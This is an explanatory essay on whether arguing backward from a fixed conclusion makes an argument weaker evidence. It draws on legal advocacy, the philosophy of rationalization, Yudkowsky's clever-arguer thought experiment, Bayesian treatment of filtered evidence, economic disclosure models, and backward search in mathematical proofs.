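# Does reasoning backward from a fixed conclusion make arguments less reliable evidence?

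## What it means to argue from a fixed conclusion

A conclusion-first argument is one whose author settled on the conclusion before finding the reasons for it. A mathematician who suspects that a theorem is true will often start from the theorem, ask what would be enough to establish it, then ask what would be enough to establish that, and continue until reaching something already known. A criminal defence lawyer works in the same direction, starting from the client's innocence and looking for the facts, witnesses and doubts that would persuade a jury of it.

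People trust the two results very differently. Once a competent referee has gone through the proof, hardly anyone cares that the mathematician wanted the theorem to be true. Hardly anyone believes in a defendant's innocence because the defendant's own lawyer argued for it. This is no slur on lawyers, since the law gives them the job in that form. Justice Byron White, in *United States v. Wade*, a US Supreme Court case of 1967, wrote that the state has a duty to establish the facts but that the system assigns defence counsel "a different mission". Counsel defends the client "whether he is innocent or guilty", need present nothing even when counsel knows what happened, and will normally try to make a truthful witness look unsure. (White was arguing for a conclusion of his own, that police could hold identification line-ups without defence lawyers present, so he had some reason to stress this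 side of the job.)

The mathematician and the lawyer both reason backward from a fixed conclusion, but we trust the mathematician's argument more, in large part because we can check it more fully. A referee can test every step of a proof, and a step that passes is valid whatever the mathematician hoped to prove. A jury can test what the lawyer puts forward but not what the lawyer left out. Anyone who has to decide whether to rely on an argument faces the same problem, whether that is a juror, a regulator, a journal editor or an AI system. This report calls any such person or system an *overseer*.

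### Search, presentation and motive

"Reasoning backward" can refer to the order in which someone searched for an argument, the order of the finished text, or the motive for favouring the conclusion. People mix up these three meanings, which seems to cause most of the confusion about conclusion-first arguments.

Backward search starts from a goal and looks for premises that would be enough to establish it. Forward derivation starts from accepted premises or evidence and draws whatever conclusions follow. Both can produce exactly the same text, and a reader of that text cannot tell which method was used.

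A finished text usually runs from premises to conclusion, whatever order its author worked in. Even then, the conclusion can be a reason to believe the premises. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell spent hundreds of pages of *Principia Mathematica* (1910) deriving ordinary arithmetic from a few logical axioms, though nobody needed the derivation to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. They concede in the preface, which Nelson (2006) quotes in *What the Problem with Aquinas Isn't*, that the early deductions mostly give reasons "for believing the premises because true consequences follow from them".

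People can argue from a fixed conclusion with or without a self-interested motive. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) imagine a study by an ice cream manufacturers' lobby which finds that eating lots of ice cream adds three years to life. A sensible reader immediately decides that the study is poor and looks for the flaw. The reader starts from a conclusion, but the search is reasonable because there are good grounds for suspicion. In their other example, a newspaper seller mistakenly gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. Dana wants to keep the money, and so comes to think that the seller is a fool, that last week's papers were wet, and that everybody keeps wrong change anyway. If someone else had received the $20, Dana would have thought it plainly wrong to keep it.

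Wanting $20 affects how long Dana looks for reasons and how good a reason Dana requires, but it has no bearing on whether keeping the money is right.

### Two questions for an overseer

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds. For example, if a claim starts at even odds, 1:1, and we observe something that had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds become 4:1, and the claim's probability rises from 50% to 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

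Suppose the observation is that a defence lawyer argued for acquittal. Once a case has gone to trial, this happens about 99% of the time whether the client is innocent or guilty. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a juror who started at even odds should stay at even odds. If the observation is instead that a referee checked a proof and found no error, the ratio is very large. A false theorem has no valid proof, so the denominator is only the chance that the referee misses the flaw.

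An overseer can therefore ask two questions about any argument: whether it holds, and what they can infer from the fact that someone offered it. They can infer nothing from the fact that the lawyer gave the speech, but its argument can still hold, for instance if it points out that a timestamp already in evidence contradicts a witness. American juries get roughly this advice. The Ninth Circuit's *6.7 What is Not Evidence*, the model instruction for federal trials in the western states, tells jurors that what lawyers say is "intended to help you interpret the evidence" and is not itself evidence.

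Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in an online guide to bad arguments, draws a slightly different line, between an argument's premises and its reasoning. Facts about a speaker can matter when the speaker is giving testimony. They can also matter to an argument's premises, which often rest on somebody's word. They don't matter to the step from premises to conclusion, which anyone can assess without knowing who took it. Whether an argument holds depends on both its premises and its reasoning, so an overseer who can verify only the reasoning still has to consider the source.

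### What is supposed to be wrong with it

The American philosopher C.S. Peirce thought that arguing from a fixed conclusion damages reasoning in general. In a passage in the Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on “Sham Reasoning”* (2024), he describes people who claim to regulate their conduct by reason but have learned to check where a method will lead before they agree to use it. By then "it is the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be", which Peirce calls sham reasoning. He thought science needs people who commit themselves to an experimental inquiry before they know how it will come out. Where sham reasoning spreads, he expected people to treat reasoning as "mainly decorative", to demand that it be easy, and to hire a specialist whenever it can't be. The philosopher Susan Haack (1995) thought this was coming true, with advocacy "research" so common that people were losing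 their grip on the concepts of truth and reason. Neither offers much quantitative evidence, and Peirce supports his prediction of decline with the history of Constantinople.

If the charge is only that someone knew the conclusion in advance, it applies to the mathematician too. Haack's later wording is narrower and better. In *Manifesto of a Passionate Moderate*, quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Sham Inquiry*, Haack describes the sham reasoner as making a case for a proposition to which their commitment is already "evidence- and argument-proof". A mathematician who drops a conjecture after finding a counterexample has no such commitment.

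The same ambiguity appears in a dispute about Thomas Aquinas. Russell complained that Aquinas already knew the truth from the Catholic faith before he began to philosophize, and that finding arguments for a conclusion given in advance is "special pleading". The philosopher Anthony Kenny replied that Russell was in no position to complain, having spent years trying to prove that 2 + 2 = 4. Graham Oppy defended Russell in *On the Lack of True Philosophic Spirit in Aquinas* (2001), arguing that *Principia Mathematica* was meant to show that arithmetic follows from logic, which was an open question, and not to persuade anyone that 2 + 2 = 4. On Oppy's reading, Aquinas's fault was to give reasons other than his real ones, which were scripture and tradition.

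Nelson replied that a belief often has no single real reason. He believes the Pythagorean theorem because of a textbook, several teachers and more than one proof. Besides, Aquinas wrote the *Summa Contra Gentiles* for readers who did not accept scripture, so he had to argue from premises they shared. Nelson seems right about whether the arguments hold, since a sound argument is no worse because its author has another one. Oppy's complaint has more force on the second question. If the stated reasons could all fail without changing the author's mind, then an overseer can't judge how strong they are from the author's conviction. In Aquinas's favour, his search for arguments could still fail, whatever he had fixed in advance. He concluded that nobody can demonstrate that the world had a beginning, although such a demonstration would have suited Christian doctrine very well.

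Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that looking for reasons after the fact is often fine. They call it *rationalization* when a factor with little bearing on the truth makes a person favour the conclusion and biases the search for justifications, but never appears among them. They offer two tests. The first is whether the person would have stayed about as confident if the stated justifications had not been available, either by finding others or by giving up on justifying the conclusion. The second is whether the person would still have thought those justifications good enough without the preference. A yes to the first and a no to the second suggest rationalization but don't prove it, since even a hardened rationalizer sometimes lands on excellent reasons. Someone can also begin with a prejudice, come across fully adequate grounds, and hold the view on those grounds from then on, which Schwitzgebel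 and Ellis call "basis shifting".

A 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner shows what a biased search for reasons can look like from outside. Participants judged college applicants who had either strong board scores and mediocre school records or the reverse, then ranked how much each criterion should matter. Those who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to give more weight to board scores when the Black applicant's scores were low, and more weight to school records when the Black applicant's record was weak. Either ranking looks reasonable by itself, so the bias is visible only when cases are compared, and an overseer who sees a single argument can't make that comparison. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent biased reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers were as likely as other people to change their verdicts on moral dilemmas when the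 order of presentation changed, and at least as likely to endorse principles afterwards that would justify those verdicts.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis grant that rationalization has some benefits. A field may need stubborn advocates for unpopular theories. It may also not matter why a philosopher holds a view, if critics quickly refute the bad arguments and the good ones survive. They weigh these benefits against overconfidence, mutual distrust, and the fact that no one, including the person arguing, can criticize that person's real reason. In a shorter blog version, Schwitzgebel and Ellis add a direct harm to the listener. If a peer finds a reason convincing, that is some evidence that the listener should too, but the inference fails if the reason isn't what convinced the peer. They also doubt that critics will refute the bad arguments, because quality is hard to judge in moral philosophy, and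 if most of the community leans the same way, weak arguments on that side may survive.

The most direct objection to all this comes from a forum post, *Against the Bottom Line*, by a user of the rationality forum LessWrong who goes by gRR. It answers an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *The Bottom Line*, which gRR took to forbid starting with a conclusion and filling in the arguments. gRR thinks that nobody can follow such a rule, because an argument without a destination doesn't go anywhere. What actually happens, on gRR's account, is this:

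1. A conclusion arrives by intuition, from a process mostly closed to introspection.
2. The thinker looks for a chain of reasoning that supports it.
3. The thinker checks the chain, and changes or discards whatever turns out to be defective.

Bias occurs at the third step. People stop checking too early when they like the result, and when an argument fails, they look for a better argument for the same side rather than arguments for the alternatives.

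Commenters replied that a conclusion is only a candidate, not a bottom line, if it can still be rejected at the third step. gRR came to agree that it counts as a bottom line only if one writes it and will "refuse to change it forever after". That is close to Haack's narrower definition. One commenter described testing a candidate properly when facing a hard decision. They picked an option more or less at random, spent hours defending it against imaginary relatives and colleagues, found it too hard to defend, tried the other option, and switched.

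Another commenter explained why mathematicians can more safely start from a conclusion. Somebody who picked theorems at random and set out to prove them would mostly fail, because checking a proof is relatively easy. Outside mathematics, the commenter wrote, the same approach is "usually feasible and costly". The discussion also considers what an overseer should infer from Bob, a partisan who badly wants X to be true and looks for a proof. As an illustration, suppose X starts at even odds and Bob would find a proof 60% of the time if X is true, and never if it is false. A valid proof would settle X regardless of Bob's partisanship. If Bob finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/1, and the probability of X falls to about 29%. Bob's search can therefore move the overseer's belief in either direction. But this depends on the overseer knowing that Bob looked, and on it being possible for Bob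 to fail, whereas a defence lawyer nearly always finds something to say.

### The genetic fallacy

An old objection to this is that where an argument came from is irrelevant. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the *genetic fallacy*. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Boudry, 2021) gives a standard example. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against smoking bans elsewhere. That argument is worthless, because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Likewise, if someone has the proof that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter whether they came to believe it while drunk or to win a bet.

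Without such a proof, Boudry argues, a claim's origin is often very informative. If we learn that a friend has persecutory delusions, we should take the friend's claim that the CIA is tapping the phone less seriously, although it might still be true. Yudkowsky makes much the same distinction in *The Genetic Fallacy*. It no longer matters that the chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, because experiments have since established the structure. When the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky thinks people should consider a claim's source, but should still give technical arguments priority over psychoanalysing the people who make them.

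Klement (2002) points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a belief is probably true if it came from a reliable process, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, but that coming from an unreliable process doesn't make a belief probably false. A magic eight-ball answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time. In the terms used above, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so one should return to whatever one thought before hearing it. A source counts against a claim only if it is *anti-reliable*, meaning wrong more often than right. Klement thinks such sources are rare, though teenagers determined to disagree with their parents may be an example. So discovering that an argument is a rationalization normally cancels whatever weight the overseer had given to the arguer's say-so, but it doesn't refute the conclusion or undermine any step the overseer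 has checked.

Even mathematicians rely on how an argument was produced more than the example of the primes suggests. Klement imagines a mathematician who finishes a long, intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether it can be right. The mathematician is reassured partly by a record of constructing proofs without mistakes. Remembering that this proof was written in a hurry, under pressure to publish, weakens that reassurance. This gives the mathematician a reason to recheck the proof, but not to think the theorem is false.

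## A hired arguer and two boxes

The essay that gRR was answering, Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007), makes its case with a thought experiment. Somebody is auctioning two sealed boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Various signs, none perfectly reliable, help indicate which one. For example, a box with a diamond is more likely than an empty box to have a blue stamp. A *clever arguer* offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond, then fills the lines above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A. A *curious inquirer* looks at the same boxes, lists every sign first, and then calculates from the list that B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

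Yudkowsky thinks that the inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond and that the arguer's is not. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Words on paper are evidence about the boxes only if different words would have tended to appear had the diamond been somewhere else.
2. The arguer wrote "B" because B's owner paid more. If A's owner had paid more, the same arguer, looking at the same boxes, would have written "A".
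3. Once the arguer has written the conclusion, neither the ink nor the boxes change. Among all the cases in which such an arguer writes "B", the diamond is in box B in some fixed fraction of them, and nothing the arguer adds on the lines above can alter that fraction.
4. So the written conclusion is evidence of who bid higher. It is evidence about the diamond only if the bidding was.

The inquirer's 85% depends on the signs, and the signs depend on where the diamond is, so different signs would have led to a different number.

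The bidding could carry some information. Yudkowsky suggests that owners might be keener to hire an arguer when they think there is a good case for their box, or might bid more when they fear their box is a poor one. If the owners can't read the signs at all, their bids don't depend on where the diamond is, and the arguer's conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the defence lawyer's speech.

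This seems right about the bottom line, but a listener usually hears the rest of the sheet too. If the arguer truthfully reports that box B has a blue stamp, the listener has learned something that is more probable if B holds the diamond. The third step averages over all the sheets such an arguer might write for B, some of which list nine good signs and others two bad ones. The blogger dkl9 (2023) makes a similar objection in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*. For many false claims, even a clever arguer can't put together a convincing case, so a convincing case is some evidence that the claim is true. dkl9 adds that if convincing cases for false claims are easy to make, the problem is in what the listener finds convincing.

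Yudkowsky meant the thought experiment mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. A driver who hears the brakes squeal and doesn't want to pay for new ones can find reasons to think the old ones are fine. Whether the driver survives depends on the policy that chose the conclusion, here "never repair anything expensive", and not on the reasons.

### Four true signs

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a companion post on the Read the Sequences site, Yudkowsky asks what a listener should do when they can't inspect the boxes and have only the word of an arguer who never lies but doesn't tell everything. If the listener takes each true fact at face value as evidence, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make them believe anything. Yudkowsky answers that the listener has learned both the fact and that this arguer chose to mention it. How much that choice matters depends on the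 arguer's *selection rule*, the rule by which they decide which facts to show.

The post illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show. One of three doors hides $100,000. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which turns out to be empty. The contestant's best choice now depends on the rule the host was following, even though the contestant sees the same thing under each rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the money is behind door 3 two times out of three, and the contestant should switch. If the host opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the contestant should keep door 1.

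Selected facts about the boxes work the same way. Suppose there are ten independent signs, each of which points to the right box with probability 0.6. Before anyone speaks, the diamond is equally likely to be in either box. The arguer then shows the listener four genuine signs, all pointing to B. A sign pointing to B is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the diamond is in B as if it is in A.

| Selection rule | What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio for B | Probability of B |
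|---|---|---|---|
| Choose four signs without looking at them, then show them | Four signs point to B | 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 | 84% |
| Show every sign that favours B | Four signs point to B and six point to A | 1.5⁴/1.5⁶ ≈ 0.44 | 31% |
| Show exactly four favourable signs whenever there are that many | At least four signs point to B | 0.945/0.618 ≈ 1.53 | 60% |

A listener who takes the four signs at face value is assuming the rule in the top row, which a paid arguer is very unlikely to follow. If the arguer shows every favourable sign, the six missing signs must all point to A, and together they outweigh the four on display. If the arguer always stops at four, perhaps because the audience won't sit through more, the listener learns only that there were at least four favourable signs. That happens 94.5% of the time if the diamond is in B and 61.8% if it is in A, so it is weak evidence for B, of the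 kind dkl9 had in mind.

The 60% figure also depends on the arguer choosing at random among the favourable signs. Suppose instead that the arguer works down a numbered list and stops at the fourth sign that favours B. If the four are numbers 7, 8, 9 and 10, a listener who knows the method can tell that the first six all pointed to A, and B is back at 31%.

The curious inquirer would also have concluded 31%, after counting the same four signs for B and six for A. So an arguer paid by B's owner can tell a listener everything that an impartial inquirer could, provided the listener knows how many signs there are and that the arguer is showing every sign that favours B.

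This conflicts with a stronger claim in Yudkowsky's *A Rational Argument* (2007), that nobody can build a rational argument for a conclusion they specified in advance. His example is the campaign manager for Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, who is running for mayor. A local newspaper sent the candidates 16 questions, but its offices were destroyed before it could publish the answers. Snodgrass compares well with the other candidates on every question except whether he has ever been a supervillain, and the manager is tempted to publish the questionnaire without that question. Yudkowsky thinks the manager went wrong earlier, by checking whether the questionnaire was favourable before deciding whether to publish it. In his view, the only honest method is to compare all the candidates first and then work for the best one.

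The missing question would mislead voters who didn't know about it. But if the manager published all 16 answers, and voters could see that there were 16, they could weigh them as well as anyone. The manager's motives would still matter when voters judged what other evidence might exist, such as a second questionnaire on which Snodgrass did badly. Yudkowsky comes closer to this in reply to commenters, where he says that valid evidence stays valid whatever the motives of the person citing it, but that the listener may have "to infer the existence of evidence not seen" because of the process behind the argument.

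Commenters on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* also discussed how a listener's belief should change while the arguer is still talking. One thought the listener should start below 50% to compensate for the one-sided speech to come. Another replied by imagining an arguer who announces the topic and is immediately struck by lightning. The listener has learned almost nothing about the boxes, so the probability should still be about 50%. On Yudkowsky's account, the probability starts at 50%, rises with each point, and falls sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then learns that no more points are coming.

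With ten signs, if the arguer recites every favourable one in random order, B's probability is about 51% after the second, 54% after the third and 60% after the fourth. If the arguer then says "therefore", the listener learns that no favourable signs remain, and the probability drops to 31%. Most people lead with their best points, so a weak opening suggests that nothing better is coming, and a listener may be able to lower the estimate before the argument ends.

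Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument just because someone selected its facts. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already, including the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to suppose that the arguer is hiding further points in their favour. They should therefore give the facts they have just heard full weight. Listeners who are new to the subject and have heard only one side most need to worry about selection.

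### Can a known bias mislead?

An arguer who follows a known selection rule can't expect to shift a careful listener towards the client's box on average. This follows from a theorem of probability that Yudkowsky, in another essay on Read the Sequences, calls *conservation of expected evidence*. Before seeing a piece of evidence, the average of the probabilities one might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is to come about, must equal the probability one holds now. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

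P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the principle's more usual name, the law of total expectation, and points out that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

Suppose the arguer shows four favourable signs whenever there are four to show, and otherwise says nothing. The listener starts with 50% confidence in the conclusion. About 78% of the time, the arguer finds four signs and the listener's confidence rises to 60%. The other 22% of the time, the arguer is silent and it falls to about 13%. The average is 0.78 × 0.605 + 0.22 × 0.125 ≈ 0.50, the same as at the start.

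A less careful listener takes the four signs at face value and reads nothing into silence. This listener's belief that box B holds the diamond rises to 84% in 78% of cases and stays at 50% in the rest, so it averages about 76%, although B holds the diamond only half the time. Paying the arguer achieves something only if some listeners reason this way. The careful listener will also often move in the wrong direction, since the arguer can find four favourable signs 62% of the time when box B is empty. But the careful listener moves only to 60%, and the cases in which the arguer finds fewer than four signs offset these errors.

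The theorem also rules out some ways of interpreting evidence. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of many accused witches. Accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled after being denounced, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from leaving. But if fleeing makes guilt more probable, staying has to make it less probable, at least slightly. Spee could see the problem because he had watched many cases, whereas someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of the two explanations.

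In *Rationalization*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky applies the same theorem to one's own reasoning. Anyone who can tell in advance which way an inquiry will move their beliefs should move them before starting. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people could deliberately rig their own inquiries. Someone who wanted to believe in God, for instance, might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

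*The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, by Salow, argues that people can't knowingly bias their own inquiries. Salow counts an inquiry as biased towards a claim if, given what the inquirer knows at the start, the expected change in the evidence's support for the claim is positive. Suppose someone tries to bias an inquiry against evolution by reading a creationist book instead of a biology textbook. They already expect the book to contain some facts that are awkward for evolution, so their present view should allow for such facts. The book will push them towards creationism only if its facts are more impressive than they expected, and it will strengthen the case for evolution if its facts are less impressive. They can't reasonably expect in advance that the facts will exceed their expectations.

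Salow makes the same point about a jury that has just heard the prosecution. The jurors knew that they would hear only incriminating facts, so they shouldn't yet become more confident that the defendant is guilty if those facts are no stronger than one would expect from a prosecutor, even if the case looks strong. The paper's title refers to a case in which you would like to believe that your colleagues like you, so you ask a loyal friend who knows the truth to tell you if they do and to say nothing if they don't. This is pointless, because you would know what the silence meant.

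Some ways of manipulating one's own beliefs do work, but Salow excludes them because they depend on a lapse of some kind. You could print the case against a claim in Comic Sans, knowing that this will make you take it less seriously. You could ask a friend to tell you a year from now that you are popular, and rely on forgetting that you asked. Salow also grants that selective reading may be quite effective on real people, who tend to give too little weight to how their evidence was selected. So the listeners a hired arguer actually meets differ greatly from the ideal listener, whom a known selection rule can't mislead on average.

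You can't guarantee yourself evidence for a conclusion, even by continuing an inquiry until you get the result you want. If you know that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, you can keep tossing it until heads are ahead, which is certain to happen eventually. But having more heads than tails isn't always evidence of bias. If the biased coin would land heads two times in three, stopping after one toss that lands heads favours bias by only 4 to 3, while stopping when heads first pull ahead at 50 to 49 favours a fair coin by about 240 to 1. As Salow explains, results that favour bias are more common, but they are generally weak evidence, and the two kinds of result balance out.

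Salow calls the informal argument suggestive but not a "knock-down argument". The formal version assumes perfect logic, no forgetting, and what philosophers call the *access principle*, which says that your evidence always establishes what is and isn't part of it. Many philosophers reject this principle. They would say that someone who looks at a red wall in normal light has conclusive evidence that it is red, whereas someone who looks at a white wall under a red lamp has evidence only that it looks red, and can't tell that they lack the conclusive evidence.

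Salow replies with another scheme for finding out whether you are popular. You ask a friend to paint a white wall red if people like you, and to shine a red light on it if they don't. Then you look at the wall. If the critics are right, you will get either conclusive evidence that you are popular or no evidence at all, so you can only gain. Salow finds this absurd and takes it as a reason to accept the access principle. Salow shows that, in the idealized setting, people can rig their inquiries if and only if the principle fails, but concedes that the principle is radical and that some readers will prefer to give it up and accept that rigging is possible. Most listeners don't have to settle this, but the guarantee against being misled on average depends on their being able to tell what they have and haven't heard.

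### Silence as bad news

So far we have taken the arguer's selection rule as given. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that, under some conditions, a suspicious audience can force an arguer to reveal everything.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), Grossman describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can put the exact number on the label, write "at least six", or write nothing, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to the label. Suppose buyers assumed an unlabelled box was average, with 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 would then label the box to get a better price. The unlabelled boxes would hold between 0 and 50,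 with an average of about 25 if all numbers are equally common, so every seller with more than 25 would add a label as well. This continues until buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty. In the same way, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven.

Economists call this *unravelling*. It doesn't require competition between sellers, or any honesty from the seller beyond not lying outright. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer's best policy is extreme scepticism, which means assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

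A sceptical listener would treat any of the ten signs that the arguer doesn't show as pointing to A. An arguer with seven favourable signs who showed only four would leave the listener 31% confident in B. Showing a fifth would raise this to 50%, a sixth to 69% and a seventh to 84%, so the arguer does best by showing all seven. The listener can then count the other three against B. Stopping at four makes sense only if something prevents the arguer from showing more. Milgrom also considers this case, with a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. There is then an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported.

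Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for full disclosure of verifiable facts. Disclosing must cost nothing, and the audience must know that the speaker has the information. If disclosing is costly, a seller with moderately good news may keep quiet, so silence no longer implies the worst. On the second condition, Milgrom noted that the proof in effect lets the buyer verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying a salesman with an unknown number of facts, but left this for later work.

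Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who keep quiet about things like their own forecasts of annual earnings. Publishing a forecast might move the share price but wouldn't change what the company goes on to earn, so the usual excuse about helping competitors doesn't apply. One explanation for the silence is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast at all. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, another set of Duke slides, works through a model of this based on Dye's paper and a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. With probability p the manager knows nothing and has to stay silent. Otherwise the manager knows the company's value and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Investors pay some price y for a company whose manager is silent, so a manager who knows the value reveals it only if it is above y. In equilibrium y has to equal the average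 value of all the silent companies, and this gives

p(μ − y) = (1 − p) ∫F(x)dx,

where μ is the average value of all companies, F(x) is the probability that a company is worth x or less, and the integral runs from the lowest possible value up to y. The solution always lies between the lowest value and the average. Investors are suspicious of silence, but they don't assume the worst, because some silent managers really don't know anything.

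In the apple example, suppose that a box is about equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100. If there is a 10% chance that the seller never counted them, buyers will treat an unlabelled box as holding about 24 apples. A seller who has counted five can say nothing and get the price of 24. Sellers who didn't count lose money, because their boxes hold 50 apples on average but also sell as if they held 24. Buyers pay the right price on average, as conservation of expected evidence requires, but they can't tell which boxes are nearly empty. If the chance that the seller didn't count is 50%, the figure rises to 41. Even if the chance is only 1%, sellers with fewer than about nine apples can still get a better price by saying nothing.

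The same doubt helps the arguer with the boxes. Suppose the arguer shows every favourable sign they know of, but the listener thinks it equally likely that they examined all ten signs or a random four. If the arguer shows four signs pointing to B, the likelihood ratio is about 0.87, and the listener gives B a probability of 47%. If the arguer had in fact examined all ten signs and found six against B, a listener who knew this would give B a probability of 31%.

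Jiang uses the model to predict that companies will reveal more bad news as the date of an earnings announcement approaches, because investors become surer that the managers know the figures. Jiang also predicts that managers will be more likely to reveal bad news after investors have heard bad news from another source, such as an analyst or another company in the same industry.

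## Proofs found by working backward from the theorem

If a mathematical proof's premises are true and every step is valid, the theorem is true, whatever the author left out. The hired arguer's four signs gave no such guarantee, because a listener who then heard about six signs for the other box would have to change their mind. So a reader who can check the whole proof loses nothing if its author looked only for ways to support the theorem.

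### Searching from the goal

A mathematician who searches backward does roughly this:

1. State the goal.
2. Find one or more statements that would be enough to establish it.
3. Treat any of these that still lack a proof as new goals, and repeat.
4. When only known facts remain, write the steps out in the opposite order, from the known facts to the theorem.

The mathematician George Pólya gives an example in *How to Solve It* (1945). You are standing by a river with a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail, and you want exactly six quarts of water. You would have six quarts if you could pour exactly three out of a full large pail. You could do that if the small pail already held one quart, since it would then have room for three more. You can get one quart by filling the large pail and emptying four quarts out of it twice. You then carry out these steps in the opposite order.

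Pólya took the method from Greek geometry. In the fourth century, Pappus of Alexandria called searching backward from the goal *analysis* and writing up the proof from known facts *synthesis*.

The second step can lead to a dead end, because a statement that implies the goal may be false even when the goal is true. For example, a number must be greater than 2 if it is greater than 5, but the number might be 3. The mathematician then has to look for another statement that implies the goal.

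The steps of a backward proof can also be years apart. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from part of a conjecture about elliptic curves, a kind of equation that seems to have little to do with Fermat's. Andrew Wiles then set out to prove that part, and his proof, completed with Richard Taylor's help, appeared in 1995.

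Searching backward from the goal often takes less work than deriving forward, because most of what follows from the known facts is irrelevant to the goal. Suppose a proof takes six steps. If each statement leads to ten new ones, someone deriving forward could write down a million statements before reaching the theorem. If, at each stage, there are only three statements that would each be enough to prove the current goal, someone searching backward has at most 3⁶ = 729 chains to try. These numbers are illustrative, and in some problems deriving forward takes less work.

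 Nobody works out 17 × 23 by starting from the answer, for instance.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that many people count as the first AI program, to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica* by working backward. To prove a statement B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Newell, Simon and Shaw compared working backward with deriving everything from the axioms until the right theorem turned up. They called the latter the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the museum.

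### Which way the steps run

The *arithmetic mean* of two numbers is half their sum, and their *geometric mean* is the square root of their product. For 2 and 8, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 4. For any two non-negative numbers a and b, the arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean. A backward search for a proof might go like this:

1. The goal is (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab).
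2. It would be enough to show that a + b ≥ 2√(ab), because we could then halve both sides.
3. For that, it would be enough to show that (a + b)² ≥ 4ab. Neither a + b nor 2√(ab) is negative, so we could take the square root of both sides.
4. Multiplying out the bracket turns this into a² + 2ab + b² ≥ 4ab.
5. For that, it would be enough to show that a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, because we could then add 4ab to both sides.
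6. The left side is (a − b)², and the square of a real number is never negative.

To check the proof, we read it from the bottom up. We start with (a − b)² ≥ 0, add 4ab to both sides, take square roots, and halve. Each step follows from the one before, so the theorem is true. Textbooks normally print only this version, which may leave a student wondering why anyone would think to start with (a − b)².

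Taking the square root is valid here only because the theorem is restricted to non-negative numbers. If a and b are both −1, then (a + b)² and 4ab are both 4, so the third line holds. But a + b is −2 and 2√(ab) is 2, so the second line is false.

Now compare a well-known false proof:

1. Suppose that 1 = −1.
2. Square both sides, which gives 1 = 1.
3. This is true, so 1 = −1.

The second line follows from the first, but the proof requires the first to follow from the second. It doesn't, because two different numbers can have the same square. Both proofs start from the goal and square both sides, but we can undo the squaring only in the first proof. The false proof derives consequences from its goal, when we need to find premises that imply the goal.

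The equation 1 = 1 is true whether or not 1 = −1, so finding that it is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for or against the goal. Deriving consequences is still a good way to test a conjecture, since a single false consequence refutes it.

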